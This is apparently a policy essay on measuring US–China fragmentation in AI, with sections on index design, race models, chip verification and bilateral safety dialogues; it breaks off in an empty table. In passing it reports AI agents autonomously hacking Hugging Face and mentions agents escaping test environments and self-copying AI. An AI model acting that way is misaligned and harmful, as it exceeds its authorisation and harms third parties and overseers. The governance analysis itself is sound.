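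Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate the economic effects of an unexpected rise in the index. Their main analysis assumes that economic conditions can't affect fragmentation within the same quarter. Under that assumption, a rise of one standard deviation lowers GDP per person by up to about 0.4%, with the largest drop one to two years later. The losses are larger in emerging economies than in advanced ones. The harm from rising fragmentation is immediate, but the benefits of falling fragmentation take two to three years to appear.

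A second method uses 24 historical episodes, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the fall of the Berlin Wall, to identify changes in the index that the economy probably didn't cause. It gives a larger fall of 0.7%, which the researchers attribute to correcting measurement errors in the index. But this estimate is less certain than it looks, because the episodes explain little of the index's unexpected movement, with a correlation of only about 0.15. The published regression implies an F-statistic of about 7, and economists often want at least 10 before they trust this kind of method.

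### What does the index measure?

Hack (2024) discussed the paper at a Dutch central bank conference and asked what the index was meant to measure, and why it needed both outcome indicators, such as trade flows, and barrier indicators, such as the number of trade restrictions. The revised paper partly answers this. In one test, its outcome indicators formed one factor and all the others formed a second, and both factors still moved closely with the main index. BBVA Research's *A New Set of Structural Indicators* (2025) uses only barriers in its fragmentation index: trade barriers, capital controls and financial sanctions. That index is easier to interpret, but it can't show whether the barriers reduced any flows.

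Hack's more serious objection is that the model removes a straight-line trend from every indicator. The index may therefore measure departures from a trend rather than the level of fragmentation, and we can't easily use it to judge whether the world is more fragmented now than in the 1970s. The revised paper still removes these trends. This could make the index badly misleading for AI. If the foreign share of China's chip purchases fell by five percentage points every year, the model could remove the whole decline as a trend and show no increase in fragmentation.

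Hack also asked whether the recent surge comes from the choice of indicators, since some of the policy measures exist only for the second half of the period. The count of trade restrictions, for example, starts in 2009. Many series also end early, with five of the 16 stopping by 2019 and only six continuing into 2024. The tariff series ends in 2014, so the tariffs of the 2018–19 trade war can affect the index only through other indicators, such as uncertainty about trade policy.

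The index is also limited as a measure of blocs because trade openness doesn't record who trades with whom. If two blocs stopped trading with each other and each traded correspondingly more within itself, openness would stay the same even though fragmentation between the blocs was complete. The revised paper has separate indices for an American-European bloc, a China-Russia bloc and the rest of the world, but these also combine fragmentation within and between blocs. *Mapping geopolitical fragmentation* (Kirsamer and Riha, 2025) suits the question better because it has an index for each pair of countries.

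### Would a factor model work for AI?

A factor model keeps what the layers have in common, so it works badly if they move in opposite directions. In the invented example, the chip layer separates while the AI model layer integrates. One of these changes might end up as noise in the factor model. Or the AI model layer might get a negative sensitivity, so that more sharing of AI models would count as evidence of more fragmentation.

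The revised paper also assumes that the groups tend to move together, by setting the variance of each group's own shocks at a tenth of the variance of the common shocks. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, the exact value matters little for their central estimates but does affect the uncertainty around them. The assumption may be reasonable for trade and finance, but in AI it would prejudge whether the layers are splitting together. According to Yadav, the parts of AI that need a lot of capital have become more concentrated in a few countries, while the part that users see has spread. This is evidence about concentration, not fragmentation, but it suggests that no single hidden force drives all the layers.

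There is also much less data on AI. The economic index covers 197 quarters, while many AI indicators have only a few annual observations, and some of the most useful have only one. That is far too little to estimate a model with changing sensitivities.

### Why rankings of national strength don't measure separation

Rankings such as BCG's already combine many indicators of AI, so they may look like a ready-made alternative. BCG divides most of its 19 variables by the highest value of any country and averages the results within each of six categories, including talent, energy and compute. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) goes further and gives each country a total, which is 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China.

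The gap of 8.7 points could shrink whether China and the United States became more connected or more separate. China would become stronger if it imported more American chips, or if it replaced those imports with a larger number of its own chips.

One of BCG's variables covers a barrier between countries, the export controls on advanced chips. A country scores 1 for chip access if it faces no formal restrictions, and 0.75 or 0.5 if export controls limit its purchases. Tighter controls therefore make the country look weaker, but the score doesn't measure how many chips still cross the border. BCG's better evidence for a split is outside its scores. For example, Apple works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. A measure of separation would count how many companies have to use different AI partners in this way.

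### What could an AI index be tested against?

An index should help predict something that isn't already one of its inputs. The August 2026 paper by Eichengreen and colleagues suggests some candidates, including how quickly countries adopt AI. If fragmentation slows the spread of AI, as they argue, a country whose ties to its suppliers have weakened should adopt AI more slowly over the next few years than a similar country whose ties haven't.

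Eichengreen and colleagues find that connector countries can profit from fragmentation, which suggests a more demanding test of a combined index. Two countries could face the same average level of separation even though one has links to several technology hubs and the other has a single supplier. If the first consistently gained more from AI, an index that gave both the same score would miss an important difference between them. Eichengreen and colleagues, who pay special attention to the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, stress that gains also depend on how prepared a country is to use AI, so the test would need to compare countries with similar skills and infrastructure.

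Researchers would have to test the index against outcomes it doesn't include. If cross-border investment is an ingredient, for example, it can't also be the outcome that the index is supposed to predict. They should also check whether the index predicts adoption better than the separate layers do. If separation in chips predicts the cost of computing and separation in models predicts which chatbots people use, combining them may only lose information.

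An average of the layers' scores could miss changes in harm even if fragmentation does a lot of harm. In the theoretical model of *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, losses rise more than proportionally with the geopolitical distance between countries. If the harm from each layer similarly rose with the square of its separation score, the average of the squares in the four-layer example would increase from 0.32 to 0.36. Harm would rise by 11% while the mean score stayed at 0.525.

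### What to report for each layer

Until an index passes tests like these, a dashboard is the better choice. Each entry needs at least six pieces of information. The table fills them in for the co-authorship network in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* and for IDC's figures on Chinese chip purchases:

| Information | Research | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | Joint US–China AI papers | Foreign share of accelerators bought in China |
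| Baseline | Random networks with similar numbers of partners and links | Foreign share of the world's new compute |
| Bloc definition | Two countries, by authors' addresses | China and everyone else, by supplier's nationality |
| Date | Papers up to 2021 | First half of 2026 |
| Uncertainty | Decline holds under two other null models | 34–53%, because the data don't name every supplier |
| Known hidden links | Company research that nobody publishes | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |

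These two entries have different dates, which is by itself a good reason not to average them, because an index that combined them would not describe AI at any one time.

The baseline and the bloc definition each need a name and a one-sentence explanation, because changing either can change the result.

Hidden links are the easiest item to leave out, because nobody has a precise count of them. Baldwin (2026), in *2025 Trade*, argues that analysts have mistaken the rerouting of Chinese exports to the United States for geopolitical fragmentation. An entry for AI chips could lead to the same mistake if it covered only direct sales. Even a rough range, or a note that the size of the hidden trade is unknown, would warn readers not to treat a fall in recorded links as a complete break.

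Researchers who want a headline number could publish it below the dashboard, along with the weights they used and the range of results that other plausible weights would give. They should report that AI has become more fragmented only if the index rises under every plausible set of weights. In the four-layer example it doesn't, so the headline should be that chips separated while models integrated. If all four layers had become more separate, the index would have risen under any set of positive weights, and the choice of weights would have mattered much less.

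## Would a split make AI safety cooperation harder?

People who oppose a split often give safety as a reason. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that export controls, supply-chain decoupling and exclusive rule-making groups weaken global cooperation on AI, and that no country can deal with global challenges alone. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

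1. Some AI risks cross borders.
2. Managing those risks takes shared knowledge, comparable tests or verified limits.
3. Knowledge, tests and limits of this kind depend on working links between the blocs.
4. Fragmentation removes those links.

Few people dispute that some AI risks cross borders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that losing control of a superintelligent AI would threaten both its developer and the developer's rivals. Other failures are confined to one country. If a hiring system discriminates against applicants there, that country can fix the problem without other countries' agreement.

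Rivals can sometimes manage a shared risk with little cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say this worked because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An AI developer could similarly publish a safety method and let its rivals use it.

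The claim that cooperation depends on working links is too broad because it doesn't specify which links. For example, a country can check another's missile silos by satellite without trading or doing joint research with it.

Researchers usually measure fragmentation through papers, chips and models, but safety cooperation also involves officials and inspectors. Political rivalry may weaken both kinds of link at once, even if neither loss causes the other. Ten years ago the United States and China opened a joint nuclear-security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries nevertheless met at the centre again in July 2026. Restoring trade in chips might not have saved the official programme.

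### What each layer contributes

Research links help safety methods spread, but people can also learn a method by reading about it. Bucknall and colleagues found that most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, so ending joint papers would directly affect only a minority of the work. People who only read the papers would miss what researchers rarely publish, such as which experiments failed. Delays also do more harm when models change quickly, because a method that arrives a year late may suit only models that developers have already replaced.

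Threatening to cut off a country's chip supply no longer gives leverage once that country can supply itself. Verification, which means checking that everyone keeps to an agreed limit, can work with two separate chip supply chains, but only if both sides let someone check theirs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the agreement, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. It describes tracking new chips as feasible today because so few companies can make the parts. A split would make this harder. Inspectors who could visit only non-Chinese manufacturers would probably miss about 5% of the world's new compute today, but they would miss 40% if Chinese companies' share grew to that level.

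Methods developed to enforce export controls may also help with safety cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume an ability to check who uses a chip after its sale and to spot diversion through third countries, but don't provide it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and what for, and suggests that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. But China might be reluctant to trust tools that American agencies first used to enforce controls against it.

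*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to each AI chip to act as a trusted third party, which could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model. The design would be open source so that every country could examine it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that an agreement using these devices would ideally include every state that can make AI chips. If the blocs' chips were incompatible, engineers might have to build two versions of the device, and each side would have to trust the other's. Measuring a data centre's power and network traffic from outside the chips might avoid this problem, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods can cover every case.

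Different models may need different tests, because testers have to know how to get the best performance out of each one. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the prompt "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A tester who didn't know the equivalent trick for a rival's model could underestimate what it can do. Open-weight models reduce this problem, because testers in either bloc can experiment with them. At present this helps Americans testing Chinese models more than Chinese testing American ones, because the leading American models are closed.

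Different rules could leave the blocs without shared definitions of terms such as "incident". Suppose one bloc counts every AI agent that escapes its test environment as an incident, while the other counts only escapes that cause damage. If the first reports 30 incidents and the second reports three, nobody can tell from those totals which bloc has the bigger problem. A shared definition for reporting would fix this, even if the blocs' laws stayed different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that coordination doesn't require identical regulation, but does require attention to the gaps that arise when AI is developed and used across borders.

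### Can it be dangerous to know a rival's progress?

Links between blocs also let each side see how far the other has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI, in which knowing rivals' progress can increase the risk of disaster.

Each team has a capability, c, which the model picks at random between 0 and μ (mu). The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is:

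score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

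Knowledge is dangerous when it reveals a close race. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to challenge as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

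s = Δ / e

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the average risk for three situations. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
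| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is the safest case in every row, but a split couldn't produce it, because developers would still know their own capabilities. A split would at most move the world from the last column to the one before it. That would reduce the risk in two rows, increase it in one and leave it unchanged in another.

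A split could also make the blocs more hostile. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 and the teams could no longer see each other's progress, the risk would rise from 42% to 67% when μ is 1, and from 23% to 33% when μ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity, and warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model makes strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, only the winner's safety matters, the teams can't make a binding agreement, and each gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. The information in the model is about capabilities, so the result is not a reason to hide a safety method, especially one that slows its users only slightly.

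Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck matters too:

chance that A wins = exp(m × A's score) / (exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, the benefit of learning that the race isn't close outweighs the danger of learning that it is. Their example is the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

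Evidence from real people is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested 338 participants in two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These findings are exploratory, since the data didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. All the players could see their opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding those moves would have made the race safer.

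### The case for separation

The best security argument for separation is that sharing safety work can spread dangerous capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, makes models both safer and more useful, so a country that shares it also strengthens its rival. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons can reveal sensitive knowledge about those weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, and favours topics such as incident reporting. Officials who believe a rival would use better AI to build weapons can reasonably accept a slower spread of safety methods to slow the spread of capabilities.

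Keeping a rival behind doesn't always make a race safer, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap reduces risk only when hostility is low, and increases it when hostility is high. Export controls that widened the gap and deepened hostility could do more harm than good.

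Separation might also prevent one fault from affecting both blocs. Suppose any model has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If both blocs use the same model, it has a 10% chance of failing in both. If they use two independent models, the chance that both fail drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%. Separate models are therefore safer if a failure harms only the bloc that uses the model, but more dangerous if one failure is enough to harm everyone, as with the loss of control that worries many safety researchers.

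A split could also make narrow agreements clearer, such as limits on each bloc's chips. Today, a chip in Malaysia may have a Malaysian owner and a Chinese user, which makes it hard to decide whose limit it counts towards. If each bloc owned and used only the chips on its own territory, negotiators could write simpler limits, though they would still have to find all the chips.

### Arms control between distant rivals

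The history of arms control is the strongest support for the case for separation, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached major agreements with far fewer commercial and scientific ties than the United States and China have now. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such agreements are possible only when monitoring can reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the other side a military advantage.

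Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could count them from spy and newspaper reports, without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Checking them would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.

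The same pattern held in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made missile silos visible. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators reached the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after narrowing the inspections to one production site and finding a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others. The proposed devices for AI chips are meant to do the same for training runs.

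Trade was relevant to these agreements. *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (Yungblyud and Ilyin, 2023) describes trade, technology transfer and scientific exchange as an important part of the thaw in relations during the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Trade Expectations Fade* reports that trade was a major item at the 1972 summit, but that hopes for it were much more modest by the mid-1980s. The 1987 treaty followed anyway, so arms control doesn't require extensive trade.

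Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public tracking of large sites has located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though Epoch can link 15.7 million to the companies that own them. A full intelligence effort would presumably find more. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, hidden sites will become harder to find.

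Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing. The same data centre can run a hospital's software and train a banned model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for arms control, in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A limit on the number of very large data centres could therefore still work after a deep split, while a limit on the models inside them would probably need inspectors or trusted devices.

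### Fragmented institutions are a separate problem

Writers on AI governance often use "fragmentation" for the number of international bodies involved. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it as a patchwork of institutions that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. This kind of fragmentation can change independently of how divided the AI ecosystem is. Researchers from different blocs could write papers together and buy the same chips while a dozen bodies compete to set rules, or two blocs with separate chips and models could belong to one strong safety organisation.

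Cihon and colleagues find drawbacks both to having a single governing body and to having several. A single body can save money and carry more authority, but it can be slow to create and hard to reform. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Several bodies can adopt contradictory policies. One treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that protect the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, which climate agreements were trying to reduce. But a system of several institutions fails completely only if they all fail at once, which is an argument for having several institutions, not several models.

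Small groups may therefore be able to agree on rules faster than the whole world could. This helps less with risks that cross between the blocs, because quick agreements within each bloc don't produce one between them. Cihon and colleagues recommend tracking whether institutions contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps in existing rules. By October 2026 the international response was still fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

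### Which safety work suits rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues ask what could go wrong if rivals cooperated on four kinds of technical safety work. Verification covers ways to check claims about a model or a data centre. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do.

| Area | Could advance AI everywhere | Could help the rival more | Could expose secrets | Could let a rival do harm |
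| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification and protocols seem to be the easier areas for cooperation. The main danger in developing verification systems together is that a rival might hide a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the software in public and paying people to find faults would reduce that danger. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows, though countries sometimes use standards bodies to promote their own industries.

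These ratings are judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperating, so protocols could be the safest area to work on and still achieve very little. The ratings also hide differences within each area. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues but lists some risk evaluations among the subjects competitors can usefully work on together, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. The two positions are compatible if rivals work together on tests for false or biased answers but don't share tests for cyberattacks.

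### Which links matter for what?

Different kinds of cooperation need different links, so the effect of a split depends on which layers separate:

| Type of cooperation | Links it needs | Separation that would hurt it most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning each other about accidents | Officials who can reach each other and a shared definition of an incident | Rules |
| Spreading safety methods | Open publication, and researchers who meet or move | Research |
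| Comparing test results | Agreed procedures and access to each other's models | Models and standards |
| Limiting very large data centres | Satellite images and a way to raise complaints | None, if the sites stay visible |
| Limiting what developers train | Chip records, and inspectors or devices that both sides trust | Chips |

This mapping is based on historical cases and reasoning about how each kind of cooperation works, so it is less certain than a count of papers or chips. It still shows that governments have options between total separation and total integration. A government could stop selling advanced chips to a rival and still agree with it on how to report accidents. Two blocs could share most of their models but have no way to warn each other when one of those models fails.

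Some of these links would take a long time to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of the verification methods it examines need years of research before anyone can use them. RAND concludes from the case of permissive action links that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. If two blocs cut these contacts and negotiate only once an emergency arises, they may lack both the tools to verify an agreement and people they know on the other side.

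## How much safety cooperation still crosses between blocs?

Official cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China was stronger in late 2026 than a year earlier, but it consisted mostly of talks. The two governments had held their first official discussions of AI in more than two years and had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not announced a joint test of any model, or a limit that either side could verify. Scientists from the two countries had kept meeting, though it is unclear whether they were collaborating more than before.

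### Declarations, tests and limits

Attending the same meeting isn't cooperation in itself, because delegates can talk for two days and agree on nothing. What they produce can reach three levels:

- In a shared declaration, both sides state the same aim, such as keeping people in control of weapons.
- In a joint test, both sides examine a model using the same procedure and see the same results.
- A verified limit restricts what one or both sides may do and lets each check the other.

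Adding these together can hide a decline. If two blocs sign four declarations and run two joint tests in one year, then sign nine declarations and run no tests in the next, the total rises from six to nine even though they have stopped testing together. Weighting the counts wouldn't solve this, just as it doesn't when an index combines the layers of AI, so an indicator should report the three counts separately.

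### What the two governments have agreed

The US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 show why attendance is a poor measure of cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the AI dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The US treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. No further official AI dialogue took place for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

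Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the talks planned for September as the first official ones devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

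Days later, at the Washington summit, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

The published terms omit most of the details the channel would need to work. The White House fact sheet doesn't define what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It also isn't clear what kinds of notification each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

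The definition matters for cases like the one in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, which Chinese developers also use. The published terms do not make clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar attack.

Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that an AI channel could still help, because it requires both sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. Sun would add named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. The plan also lacks a role for AI companies, although they will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

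Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives more importance to the agencies behind the talks. It argues that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". This would help explain why the Geneva talks led to no further progress, though distrust could explain it equally well.

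The November meetings added aims but few details. Before them, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he announced that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this pledge. The first is that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that no major military operation should start without a person involved, which would still let a commander approve an operation and leave software to choose every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained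 how the pledge would work.

China's account of the same meeting is broader. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global AI rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States can consistently accept talks with Beijing while rejecting any global authority over AI, but that rejection limits how far the talks can go.

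The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described it as upcoming.

### Institutes, expert reports and the UN

Other arrangements include more countries or more scientists. None of those in the table obliges a participant to change how it develops AI.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it has produced | Highest level reached between the US and China |
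| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue | Officials from both governments | Plans for an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods | Declaration |
| Network of safety institutes | Government institutes, mostly from the US and its partners | Joint tests | None, because China is outside it |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Assessments of the evidence | Shared assessment |
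| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 193 states; a panel of 40 experts | A first session and a first report | Attendance and a shared assessment |
| Unofficial dialogues | Scientists and policy experts | A glossary, "red lines" and research priorities | Declaration |

The network of institutes has come closest to practical cooperation, but mostly within one bloc. Its ten founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already made a similar change. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 essay from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, treats the name changes as part of a shift from shared risk towards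 competition. They are weak evidence of that, because the members can run the same tests under any name.

China launched a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, in February 2025. It brings together universities, research institutes and agencies with direct government ties. China Focus cites Carnegie Endowment researchers who call it a "loose coalition" rather than a single institute. If the two networks ran the same test on the same model and compared results, that would count as a joint test between blocs.

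The International AI Safety Report crosses the divide between blocs, since China's government nominated an adviser to the first edition in 2025. It summarises evidence but makes no policy recommendations. All 193 UN member states were invited to the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, which drew on the first report of the UN's scientific panel. Measured by membership, the Dialogue is completely integrated, yet the Brookings briefing that describes the session reports that the US and China are growing further apart (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

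### Did research cooperation grow as official ties weakened?

China Focus argues that official cooperation on AI governance broke down after Trump returned to office in January 2025, while research cooperation intensified. It counts joint technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments as research cooperation. If the argument is right, measures of official contact would understate how much cooperation remains.

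The part of the essay about governments fits 2025 well. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, renamed its safety institute and held no official AI dialogue with China. But the essay's prediction that a bilateral framework might not emerge under this administration is now out of date.

The evidence that research cooperation intensified is thinner. The essay's main examples are:

- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019. They published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.
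- The International Dialogues on AI Safety have held five sessions since October 2023. The Beijing session in March 2024 named five "red lines", including AI that copies itself without human approval.
- The *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities published in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment.

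These examples show that contact survived, but not that it grew. Three of the five sessions of the International Dialogues took place in the 15 months before Trump's return, and only two in a similar or longer period afterwards. The essay's documents on the Brookings–Tsinghua talks date from 2024, so they can't show whether meetings became more frequent in 2025. The joint papers with Carnegie date from August 2024 and March 2025, one before the change of government and one after.

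Contact has continued since the essay's latest examples. Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The visit would count as cooperation only if it led to a result.

The essay's explanation of why the talks survived is more convincing. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so a new president can't end them by withdrawing government support. Climate cooperation depended on political sponsorship and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. A drawback of the talks' independence is that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency NIST. The Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes some Western researchers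 doubt that a Chinese co-author's views are independent.

A fair test would count joint texts each year under a fixed rule, such as requiring named authors from both countries, and leave out meetings that produced none. It would also separate new texts from updates, since revising a glossary takes less cooperation than writing one.

### How common are joint safety papers?

Joint papers would be better evidence than a list of dialogues, but China Focus doesn't count them. Bucknall and colleagues found that most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. This is a useful start, but the finding groups all foreign countries together, so it doesn't show how many of the papers involve China.

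Comparing safety with AI research as a whole requires a baseline for each. At NeurIPS in 2025, joint US-China work made up 2.7% of papers, with an observed-to-expected ratio of roughly 0.25. Suppose a count of 1,000 safety papers found only 20 joint ones, or 2%. Collaboration on safety would seem weaker. But suppose also that American authors wrote half of the safety work and Chinese authors 15%, with seven other countries contributing 5% each. If 300 of the papers were international and authors from different countries paired up at random, about 21% of those 300 would join the United States and China:

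(2 × 0.50 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.50² − 0.15² − 7 × 0.05²) = 0.15 / 0.71 = 0.21

That is about 63 expected papers. With 20 observed, the ratio of observed to expected papers is 0.32, higher than for AI overall. In this invented case, researchers would be more willing to work across the divide on safety than on other subjects, even though joint safety papers were rarer.

The result would also depend on what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for its English translations could return ordinary cybersecurity papers or miss work on controlling advanced AI. Researchers could have Chinese and American readers classify the same sample of papers, then report the ratio under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety.

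### Measuring cooperation directly

Counts of papers cover only research. The other indicators below follow the institutions and companies that would have to act on a shared risk.

| Indicator | Calculation | Value in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
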